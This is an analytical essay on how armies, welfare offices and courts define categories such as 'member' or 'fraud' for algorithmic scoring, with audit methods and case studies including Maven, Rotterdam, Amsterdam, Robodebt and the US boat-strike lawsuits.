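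Other things also changed besides Maven. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which, as The Intercept (2019) explained, lifted stricter Obama-era rules. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without Maven. A better study would need to identify which strikes used the software, or compare Somalia with a similar place where the rules changed but the military did not use Maven.

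The headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, implies that the software is to blame, but the text acknowledges the other causes. It also says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is true, and it weakens the case for promoting the software as a way to protect civilians, but the comparison cannot show whether Maven increased or reduced harm.

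The counts are disputed. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (February 2020) reported that Airwars had found between 71 and 139 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while the US military acknowledged two. The four years in the new study alone add up to at least 104, so Airwars has since raised its minimum. The military had sometimes classed the dead as terrorists because of unexplained "circumstantial factors". It had apparently not even described one of these people as associated with al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group.

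Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which Maven's part is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. Maven had correctly found a vehicle, but people had to decide whether its passengers were hostile. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Unless that review found a mistake, the military's records contain none that could be used to correct the software or the people using it.

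### Selective labels and feedback loops

A court sees re-arrests only among the defendants it released. An army faces the same problem, known as selective labels, because it examines some of the people it attacks and learns little about those who scored just below its cut-off. It can therefore estimate how many of its targets were fighters, but not how many fighters it missed.

Under the military-age male rule, the selection also determines the label. A dead man whom nobody can identify is recorded as a fighter because he was standing where the army struck. This differs from a court's decision to release a defendant, which can be proved wrong if the defendant commits another crime. If analysts later train a model on the strike records, it will learn to classify similar men as fighters.

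A feedback loop arises when an institution's past decisions shape the data behind its next ones. Suppose two districts, north and south, have equal numbers of fighters. In the first year an army happens to carry out 60 strikes in the north and 40 in the south. Every strike kills five men, two of them fighters, and the army records all five as fighters:

north = 60 × 5 = 300 recorded fighters

south = 40 × 5 = 200 recorded fighters

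If the army divides the next year's 100 strikes in proportion to these totals, it will again send 60 to the north and 40 to the south, and the new records will again support a split that began by chance. If it sends all 100 to the north because that district looks worse, the north will have 800 recorded fighters after two years and the south will still have 200. Dividing each district's total by its number of strikes would break this loop, because the number of fighters recorded per strike is the same in both districts. Accurate labels alone would not be enough, since 120 real fighters in the north and 80 in the south would still produce the same 60-40 split.

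Police forces face the same problem when they use records of past crimes to decide where to patrol. Lum and Isaac (2016) tested this in *To Predict and Serve?* with a simulation of Oakland, California. They ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software, on the city's police records of drug crimes. They also used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. The estimated users were spread across the city, but the recorded crimes were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods, and the algorithm sent patrols there. It would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

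Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the new records back into it. The algorithm rated it increasingly likely that those places had most of the crime. Because the 20% was assumed and no real patrols moved, the experiment shows how a feedback loop can develop but not how strong one is in practice.

More reassuringly, a randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed police analysts' maps (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*). However, two of the three researchers had helped to found PredPol, and similar results from the two methods do not show that either was fair. The type of crime probably matters as well. The trial covered burglary and car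 theft, which victims report whether or not a patrol is nearby, while police find drug offences mostly in the places they patrol.

In war, the closest thing to a victim's report is a claim from relatives, journalists or a monitoring group. Such claims sometimes change the official record. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report to Congress in which the Pentagon accepted that US strikes in 2025 killed 80 civilians at a port in Yemen and 68 at a detention centre. Airwars had referred both cases to the military. The Pentagon also accepted five deaths from a third strike, on the Yemeni capital, which was more than Airwars had first counted.

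Outsiders now have fewer official figures to compare their own counts with. By early December 2026, the military had acknowledged 106 air strikes in Somalia that year, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), but its Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025. The Pentagon's report to Congress also omits the boat strikes, so it contains no finding on whether civilians died on the boats.

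## Audits: tests that bring out the judgment in a category

An audit can examine a category before anyone acts on it, whereas casualty counts come only after an army has killed people. Auditors have examined welfare systems, hiring tools and risk scores used by courts. But most audits measure how well a system reproduces its recorded labels, and the value judgment is hidden in those labels.

### What the usual tests assume

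A fairness test usually compares a model's output with the recorded labels separately for each group of people. Suppose an auditor tests the model from the hypothetical town where analysts had labelled rescue workers as operatives, and finds that its output differs from the labels equally often in the eastern and western districts. The model passes, but it still lists rescue workers as operatives in both districts. The test doesn't count these listings as mistakes because they match the labels.

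The best-known argument about fairness concerns COMPAS, a commercial product that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a system like COMPAS cannot meet both standards. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this was a disagreement about values, and that the mathematics hid it from the people with the most at stake.

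Both sides nevertheless defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Comparing error rates between groups under that definition cannot show how poorly arrests measure crime.

### Eight questions about "member"

Social scientists test a measurement for construct validity, or how well it captures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and add a test of reliability. They regard validity as a matter of degree, and say people have to argue for it with several kinds of evidence. The table applies their tests to an army's score for "member of an armed group".

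| Test | Question | Applied to "member" |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the score stay the same if the person has not changed? | A man's score should not jump because an evacuation order made him move house |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | People who know the group read the top 50 names and find few surprises |
| Content validity | Does the measurement cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Payroll data include the group's clerks and miss its unpaid fighters |
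| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measurements of the same concept? | Scores match enrolment lists that the model never used |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other concept instead? | Scores do not follow family ties or government jobs more closely than fighting |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the model did not use? | High scorers turn up at attacks more often than low scorers |
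| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people have reason to believe about the concept? | If fighters gather before an offensive, high scorers do too |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Residents do not stop phoning rescue crews for fear of raising their scores |

Reliability is the easiest to test, because the auditor does not need to know who is a member. Some American school districts rate teachers with models based on changes in pupils' test scores. One such model gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Few teachers could change that much in a year. An army could rescore the same people a month later and investigate the largest changes, though some of those people may really have joined or left the group.

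Content validity begins with whether people agree on what the concept means. Some researchers refuse to measure a concept until they have settled on a single meaning, but Jacobs and Wallach ask only that the designers state which meaning they are using. The team that reportedly trained Lavender on a loose idea of "Hamas operative" would not have met even that demand. Content validity also covers how a formula combines the facts. The Alien Enemy Validation Guide rests on the assumption that a tattoo, a group photo and a shared flat together show membership, and nobody has published evidence that they do.

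Tests of convergent validity can give false reassurance. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of another product that also learned from arrests. If intelligence staff check the names a model flags against a database that uses the same loose definition of "operative", the model will usually seem right.

### When a score predicts something else better

Discriminant validity matters most for the town's rescue workers, and Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test for it. The auditor chooses a permissible outcome, which is a reasonable proxy for the real goal, and an impermissible one that the model should not be predicting. The simplest version has four steps:

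1. Using data set aside for the purpose, convert the model's score into a probability of each outcome separately.
2. For each person, calculate a loss for each outcome, which is a penalty for how far the probability was from what happened. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the true result.
3. Subtract the loss for the permissible outcome from the loss for the impermissible one.
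4. Test whether these differences tend to be above zero by more than chance would explain.

If they do, the model predicts the permissible outcome better and passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the model may be predicting the wrong thing or the sample may be too small. The test therefore assumes the model is invalid, and its owner must provide evidence that it is valid. If there are several permissible outcomes, the auditor ranks the losses for each person instead.

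Coston tried the method on American law school data, with a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed with gender as the impermissible outcome. It failed with race, which it predicted better than any of the three permissible outcomes for 91% of students. A second model, trained to hide race from its predictions, also failed. COMPAS did not pass either. The test did not show that COMPAS scores predicted re-arrest better than they predicted being under 25, and the result for race narrowly missed the required threshold.

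The law school result for race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data are white. A model that knew nothing about anyone could give each of them a 93% chance of being white:

loss for a white student = −ln 0.93 ≈ 0.07

loss for a guess of 50% on grades = −ln 0.50 ≈ 0.69

Race would be easier to predict than grades for every white student, which largely explains the 91%. The first step is supposed to remove the effect of such base-rate differences, but it does not remove this one. A more familiar measure, which does not depend on group size, better supports the concern. When a white and a non-white student are picked at random, the model gives the white student the higher score 89% of the time. It ranks a student with above-median first-year grades ahead of one without them only 63% of the time.

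An auditor can apply this ranking measure to the hypothetical town. With ties counted as half, the army's "operative" score ranks a random fighter above a random non-fighter 83% of the time, and a random rescue worker above a random resident with another occupation 90% of the time. The score is therefore better at finding rescue workers than at finding fighters. To calculate this, the auditor needs reliable information about a sample of residents, and somebody has to state that the score is not meant to find rescue workers.

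### Definitions that depend on the data

An auditor must define what the system is meant to find before naming an impermissible outcome. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined how often researchers provide such definitions. They rated 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that used software to measure social concepts in text, such as political bias and hate speech.

Their rubric gives a "yes" for the definition only if a paper takes the concept from an existing theory and defines it independently of the dataset and the method. A definition such as "toxicity is whatever the Perspective API labels as toxic" gets a "partial", because under that definition the API, a commercial scoring tool, could never be wrong about toxicity. Ten papers got a "yes" and seven a "partial".

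| Evidence in the 17 papers | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition independent of the data | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Reliability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement with an independent measurement | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Proof that the score does not track something else | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction of an outside outcome | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Researchers mostly checked whether their measurements were repeatable and seldom checked whether they measured the right thing. The sample is small, and Li and colleagues could rate only what the papers reported. They suggest that future work have independent raters code each paper twice. The rubric works for both academic measurements of text and government measurements of people, though their quality may differ. Under the Alien Enemy Validation Guide, anyone with eight points counts as a member, so the guide defines membership by its own scoring method and would get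 a "partial" at best.

### A thousand flagged people

These tests can be combined into a procedure for auditing a list of people.

1. Write down the legal concept that the institution says it applies, without mentioning its data. For an army, this might be "a person with a lasting role in the fighting".
2. Trace the target variable to its source. Find out who recorded the labels, with what instructions and for what original purpose.
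3. List the kinds of people on whom rival definitions disagree, such as the group's cooks, recruiters and police officers.
4. Have reviewers relabel the same people under each definition, without seeing the scores, and count the decisions that change.
5. Examine the people just above the cut-off to infer how the institution weighs its errors.
6. Compare the labels with records made outside the system, such as hospital staff lists or court files.

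Suppose a system has flagged 1,000 people as members of an armed group. The reviewers find that 900 are members under a broad definition, which includes anyone who works for the group, and 600 under a narrow one, which includes only those who fight. If everyone who meets the narrow definition also meets the broad one, the list divides as follows:

members under both definitions = 600

members only under the broad definition = 900 − 600 = 300

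members under neither = 1,000 − 900 = 100

The army can say that 90% of its list is correct, and a critic can say 60%. Of the 400 mistakes the critic counts, 300 are people who are on the list because of the definition, and the other 100 are ordinary errors. If engineers removed those 100 errors, the army's figure would rise to 100%, but the critic's would rise only to 67%.

Reviewers have to relabel individuals, because the two totals do not show how many decisions are in dispute. An unpaid farmer who joins raids may meet the narrow definition but not the broad one. If many people are like him, as few as 500 could meet both definitions. The definitions would then disagree about 500 people instead of 300.

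For the fifth step, suppose the reviewers look at the 50 flagged people with the lowest scores. Forty are members under the broad definition and 20 under the narrow one. Since a cut-off at probability p implies that a false positive is p ÷ (1 − p) times as bad as a false negative, the two definitions give different ratios:

broad = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4

narrow = 0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67

The army may believe that it gives one wrongly flagged person as much weight as four missed members, but under the narrow definition it gives that person less weight than one missed fighter.

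The reviewers could save time by relabelling a random sample. With 200 of the 1,000 people, their estimate of the disputed share would usually be within about 6 percentage points of the true figure. They should also sample people below the cut-off to look for members the system missed. If they can retrain the model on the new labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they had a model predict illness instead of health costs, they will see who would join the list and who would leave it.

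### Rotterdam: the meaning of fraud

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how they analyzed the model for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

The reporters spent nearly two years getting the material. In response to freedom-of-information requests, the city gave them the source code, a list of the 315 variables and eventually the model. It refused to release the training data but sent charts summarising them. The reporters then found the actual records, without names, in the charts' source code. They never obtained the labels, which would have shown whom investigators had found to be breaking the rules.

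With the model and the records, the team could change one characteristic at a time. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. People were 1.25 times as likely to be placed in the high-risk group when listed as women, and 2.2 times as likely when listed as having poor Dutch rather than good Dutch. Without labels, though, the reporters could not tell whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men.

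The records also showed that the training examples were unrepresentative. About half of those 12,707 people were labeled as wrongdoers, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city had picked at random to investigate. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other variable. The city's evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random.

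Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished joint investigation with WIRED, reports a more basic problem with the target variable, which combined honest mistakes with deliberate fraud. The Dutch rules require recipients to report even small changes in their finances or living situation, and many do not understand how. Gilman notes that in the United States, welfare fraud generally means intentional deception, but that before the pandemic most recorded "fraud" came from honest mistakes or from theft by others, such as caseworkers.

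Rotterdam told the reporters that it wanted to discover such changes quickly, so that people would not receive too much or too little. A label that combines mistakes with fraud is reasonable for that purpose, because the city wanted to find forms filled in wrongly. But the city also sent investigators into some people's homes, where they reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes, which makes sense only if the city suspects deception. An auditor with the labels could have separated the mistakes from the fraud and counted how many of the people the model flagged had deceived anyone.

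Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them (Pulitzer Center). The public learned how it worked only in 2023, six years after the city started using it. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, stresses how much this depended on an accident. Of the dozens of cities the reporters approached, only Rotterdam released its model.

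### Amsterdam: the choice of a fairness measure

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications to investigate further. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros, hired consultants, audited the system extensively for bias and asked welfare recipients for their views.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains what went wrong. The city readily released its code and documents, but data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records. The reporters therefore designed tests for the city to run, and the city returned only totals. The model's target variable was "investigation worthy", based on past investigations, and the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The table compares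 the first model's treatment of Dutch citizens and others in four ways.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants, and by the fourth it disadvantaged Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. It made this value judgment openly and gave its reasons, so anyone who preferred another measure could argue with them. It did not offer a similar discussion of the word "wrongly", which in all these figures means that a human investigator disagreed with the model.

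Engineers then gave some training examples more weight and others less, which almost removed the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem hardly improved. The city announced in November that it was shelving the project.

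The cut-off had been set at a score of 0.56. Over half of the training examples had the label "investigation worthy", but in ordinary work the city's staff flagged only about 7% of people. If that 7% is close to the true share, and the training cases were otherwise typical, one can convert the score into a realistic probability. With half the training examples labelled worthy, the calculation is:

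odds at the cut-off = (0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096

probability = 0.096 ÷ 1.096 ≈ 9%

At that probability, the city was treating an unjustified investigation as about a tenth as bad as a missed case. It probably never intended this, given how much it worried about unjustified investigations. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the cut-off was too low. Raising it would have been easy but would not have explained why the bias changed direction.

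### New York: audits required by law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using automated tools to screen candidates without a bias audit. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of this kind. Employers must also notify applicants, who can request an alternative.

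The required audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. It can expose discrimination, but it does not test whether the tool finds good employees. A tool that chose people for their handwriting could pass if it selected people of each sex and race at similar rates.

The city has also enforced the law poorly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a State Comptroller audit, published in December 2025, called the responsible city department's enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did little proactive checking and reviewed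 the bias audits inadequately. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The Comptroller had access to the department's enforcement work and examined whether companies complied. That examination does not show how well any hiring tool works. An employer that does not disclose its software is also hard to catch through complaints, because rejected applicants may not know that a program scored them.

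### Auditing a secret list

Armies will not publish their target lists, and they have good reasons to protect their sources, but an auditor can do useful work with partial access.

| What the auditor has | Tests that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Only the rules or a leaked form | Check whether the definition is independent of the data, and score invented people by hand |
| The model but no records | Change one characteristic of an invented person at a time |
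| Totals calculated by the institution | Compare error rates and count the decisions that change under each definition |
| Records, scores and labels | All of the tests, including relabelling and retraining |

Amsterdam's arrangement is the most promising for an army. An outside auditor could write the definitions and instructions, and reviewers with security clearance could relabel a random sample. The army would then publish only three numbers, such as 600, 300 and 100, without identifying anyone or revealing any source.

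The public would have to trust those numbers. Lighthouse Reports acknowledged that Amsterdam could have supplied false figures, though it saw no sign of this. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own results. An army has more to hide than a welfare office, so the auditor should at least draw the sample itself and have a second team relabel part of it.

Even without new data, an outsider can work out how wrong the labels would have to be to change a conclusion, a kind of sensitivity analysis that Guerdan and colleagues recommend. Suppose an army promises that no more than 20% of the people on its list will be non-fighters, and reports that 90% are affiliated with the enemy. By the calculation used for Lavender's error rate, the army breaks its promise if more than about 11% of those affiliates, or one in nine, do not fight. An outsider who knows that the enemy also runs a police force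 and hospitals can ask whether more than one in nine affiliates have civilian jobs.

When an institution has several imperfect labels, Guerdan and colleagues suggest training a model on one and testing it on the others. A child welfare agency might train on confirmed reports of abuse and test on later hospital admissions. If the model predicts both well, it is more likely to have found children at risk. This works only if the labels have different faults. An army's detention and strike records, for example, may share faults if both depend on the same informants.

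### The 300 people in dispute

An audit cannot establish which definition is right. Relabelling shows that 300 people are members under one definition and not under the other, but we cannot tell from that number whether an army may attack a cook. The auditor's choice of definitions also affects the result. An auditor who compares the US manual only with an even broader definition will find fewer disputed people than one who includes the ICRC guidance.

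Jacobs and Wallach partly bring values into the audit with their test of consequential validity, in which the auditor considers what kind of world a measurement helps to create and whether people want to live in it. That question is important, but engineers and statisticians have no special authority to answer it. An auditor who rejects a definition because of its consequences should report that separately from the findings about accuracy, so that the audit doesn't hide a value judgment of its own.

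The objection leaves most of the audit's findings intact. The 100 people who fit neither definition should come off the list whichever side is right. The size of the disputed group also matters, because a disagreement over 300 people in a thousand is worth a long argument, while one over three may not be. An auditor can also check whether an institution uses the same definition throughout, without having to decide which definition is best. If an army tells a court that it attacks only fighters, and tells its commanders that the list is 90% accurate, the auditor can show that the 90% figure includes 300 people who are not fighters under the definition used in court.

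## Contesting a category: who can object, and to what

An auditor can show that 300 of the 1,000 people on a list are members only under the broader definition, but cannot make the institution change that definition. Other bodies sometimes can, depending on what the complaint is about. A person on the list can contest his placement by arguing that he does not fit the institution's definition, or contest the definition by arguing that fitting it does not make someone a member. Most complaints procedures deal only with placement.

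### What a right of correction reaches

Suppose the army let the minibus driver see his file. It lists calls to him from two fighters' phones, but one of those fighters was trying to reach the phone's previous owner. If the driver gets the error removed, his score falls from 6 to 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, which is below a cut-off of 5. If the file is instead accurate, he has nothing to correct, because he did drive fighters to the front twice. His main objection is that driving for a fare while frightened doesn't make him a member of any group, and he can't raise that objection by correcting the file.

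Data protection law has the same limit. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to correct "inaccurate personal data". Even if that right applied to armies, it would not help the driver, because "travelled repeatedly with known fighters" is accurate.

Corrections also help only one person at a time. If all 100 people who fit neither definition appealed and won, the 300 disputed people would stay on the list, and the institution could cite 100 successful appeals as proof that its procedure works.

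People on a secret target list cannot contest their placement. Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whose phone the SKYNET program ranked highly, sued the US government in 2017 together with an American journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem. A judge dismissed Zaidan's claim because he had not plausibly shown that he was on a list of people to be killed. Kareem's claim proceeded until the government invoked state secrets, and an appeals court later held that he had not plausibly shown that he was on a list either. Because the government would not say whether either man was on a list, neither could get a court to consider whether he belonged on one.

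### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a definition can stay in use when an institution concedes individual cases. From 2015 the government looked for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the scheme divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

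Take a hypothetical student who has no income for 13 fortnights and claims benefit. He then finds a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. He has declared everything correctly:

average income = (13 × 2,000) ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The scheme would treat him as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight he was on benefit. He had to produce payslips, sometimes from years earlier, to clear himself. The scheme put anyone who failed to disprove the average into the working category "person with a debt".

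A royal commission later found that departmental lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. In early 2017 volunteers began collecting recipients' stories on a website called #NotMyDebt. That March, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. He was contesting the definition, and his reasoning applied to everyone. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and they bound nobody else. The department accepted the results in the individual cases without appealing and kept averaging.

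Legal aid lawyers then took cases to the Federal Court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government reduced her debt to zero before the judges could rule on the method. It also dropped the debt of the next claimant, Deanna Amato, but her case continued because she claimed interest on the tax refund the government had taken. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaging had not established her debt, and the court declared the demand invalid.

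That was more than four years after the scheme began. By then the government had claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. It refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and settled a class action for A$112 million. The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

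In the Netherlands, the courts upheld a strict definition of who qualified for childcare benefit. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax office reclaimed the entire year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document a €200 payment could have to repay the full €10,000. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans, and some parents lost their homes.

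A parent who contested her placement in court would usually lose, since she had failed to document the payment. She had to argue instead that a missing receipt should not cost a family a year's benefit. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, rejected that argument for years because it read the law as requiring full repayment.

The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed that many of her clients had used the same childminding agency. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported on more than 200 of these families and called for compensation. The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws took up the story the next year, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the law had always allowed smaller repayments.

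The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office had also used nationality to help decide which applications were risky, and called this discriminatory. Someone who could see only her own file would have struggled to prove this. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

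In both countries, outsiders had to collect many cases before anyone with power examined the rule. But the Dutch parliament had passed the law that officials applied harshly, whereas the Australian parliament had never authorised averaging. A court could therefore stop Robodebt by reading the existing statute, while Dutch judges first had to abandon their own interpretation of the Dutch law.

### Notice and a hearing for "alien enemies"

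The Venezuelans whom the Trump administration deported as gang members in March 2025 had no chance to contest either the definition of the category or their placement in it. That April, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. J.G.G.* that detainees must challenge removal in the district where the government holds them, and must get notice early enough to do so. It also said that judges may review both the "interpretation and constitutionality" of the Alien Enemies Act and whether the particular person is an alien enemy. Detainees can therefore contest the definition as well as their placement.

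In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, decided in May, the government had given detainees about 24 hours' notice without explaining how to object. The court held that this was not enough, but it did not rule on whether the president could use the Act against a gang.

Lower courts answered that question differently. The Act requires a declared war, or an invasion or "predatory incursion" by a foreign nation or government. A federal judge in Texas held that the gang's activities were not an invasion or a predatory incursion. A judge in Pennsylvania accepted the president's use of the Act but required 21 days' notice and a hearing, so a detainee there could contest only his own placement in the category. In September 2025 an appeals panel sided with the Texas judge, but the full court set that decision aside when it agreed to rehear the case. In December Judge James Boasberg ruled in Washington that the government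 had denied due process to the 137 men it had sent to El Salvador, and told it to propose a way to give them a hearing.

A court can answer either of these two questions without ruling on the government's scoring form. A judge hearing the barber's case does not have to accept that two customers' text messages and some tattooed stars make him a member. But if she frees him, the form stays in use, and the next man scored with it will need a lawyer too. A ruling that no invasion has taken place would protect both men without deciding whether tattoos are evidence of membership.

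### The boat strikes in court

The families of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, the two Trinidadians killed on a boat in October 2025, are making both objections. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights filed in *Burnley v. United States*, denies that either man belonged to or was affiliated with a cartel. It quotes Trinidad's government as having "no information linking Joseph or Samaroo to illegal activities". The complaint also argues that there is no armed conflict with any cartel, so nobody on such a boat could be a military target. Even if there were such a conflict, it argues, the men were civilians who took no direct part in hostilities.

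The families have little basis for contesting the men's placement in the category. They say Joseph had gone to Venezuela for fishing and farm work and Samaroo was looking after cows and goats on the same farm. The complaint discloses that Samaroo had been in prison from 2009 to 2024 for his part in a homicide. None of this can show that the men were not "affiliates", because the government has not published what the word means. If three hops are enough, a farmhand could be an affiliate through his employer's fish buyer.

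The U.S. government has so far answered neither objection. The *United States' Memorandum in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026) argues that the families sued in the wrong district, and that no district in the country would be the right one. It also argues that the two women who brought the case lack standing because no court had appointed them to represent the dead men's estates. It adds that the questions belong to the political branches and could involve state secrets.

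The families dropped a claim under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in US courts over some violations of international law. Their remaining claim, under the Death on the High Seas Act, can bring money for lost support but no punitive damages. They now allege that a naval vessel launched the attack, because that may let them sue in Massachusetts under a separate law on public vessels. They also have to persuade a court in Trinidad to declare the men dead, which is difficult without bodies. That court moved the hearing three times in the spring of 2026 before passing the case to another judge, who summoned the police and coast guard for July.

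In early December 2026 the case was still undecided, according to Grenada Chronicle's *More Than A Year Of U.S. Boat Strikes* (2026). If the judge accepts the government's arguments about venue or standing, he will not rule on the category. If the families win on the ground that there is no armed conflict, the ruling would undermine the whole campaign. A win on the fallback argument could be much narrower, because it might depend on what these two men were doing.

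Survivors can at least describe what happened to them. Sixteen Ecuadorian fishermen say US forces destroyed their boat in March 2026 and took them to El Salvador, where they spent weeks in detention. O'Brien (2026) reported their lawsuit that November in *Fishermen hit with drone strike near Galapagos sue U.S.* The men say Ecuadorian officials had inspected the boat earlier and found no drugs. The Pentagon had previously denied any part in reported incidents involving Ecuadorian fishing boats, so the men may first have to prove who attacked them.

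A second case seeks the Justice Department's secret legal opinion, dated 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike. In *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), issued on 30 September 2026, the federal judge hearing the case ruled that the Pentagon had adopted the legal opinion as "working law", the rules an agency actually applies. An agency may not keep such rules secret by calling them internal advice. The legal opinion might still be protected as a confidential communication to the president, unless officials had shared it too widely, so the judge ordered the government to tell him privately who had seen it.

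The government asked him to withdraw that order, arguing that sharing the opinion within the executive branch could never end the protection. He refused on 27 October and called its arguments baseless. The judge has the opinion, but it is not public. Kalmbacher (2026), in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*, reported that the two sides were still arguing in late November.

Publication would reveal why the government thinks it is at war, but perhaps not what makes someone an affiliate, because the targeting criteria are in a separate military order. In *Burnley*, the government describes the operation as targeting "vessels engaged in drug smuggling by international cartels". A judge with both documents could ask why the criteria reportedly don't include having drugs aboard.

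### Reviews inside armed forces

An armed force can also examine a definition before using it in an attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers software that only recommends targets. On a narrow reading, it covers the bomb but not the target list, which is information, like a map. The Israeli military describes Lavender as a database, which would put it outside the rule.

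The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that reviews should include decision-support systems that shape how forces fight. Her reading suits the purpose of the article better, since a list of people to attack affects who dies at least as much as the choice of bomb does. It needs a limit, because otherwise even ordinary spreadsheets could require legal review. One possible limit is to review only systems whose normal output is a person or object to attack. Reviewers would then need to see the definition each system uses and repeat the review whenever that definition changed, as Lavender's reportedly did during the war.

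Article 36 does not require a state to publish its weapons reviews, and a soldier or a victim's family cannot use it to obtain a review. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy.

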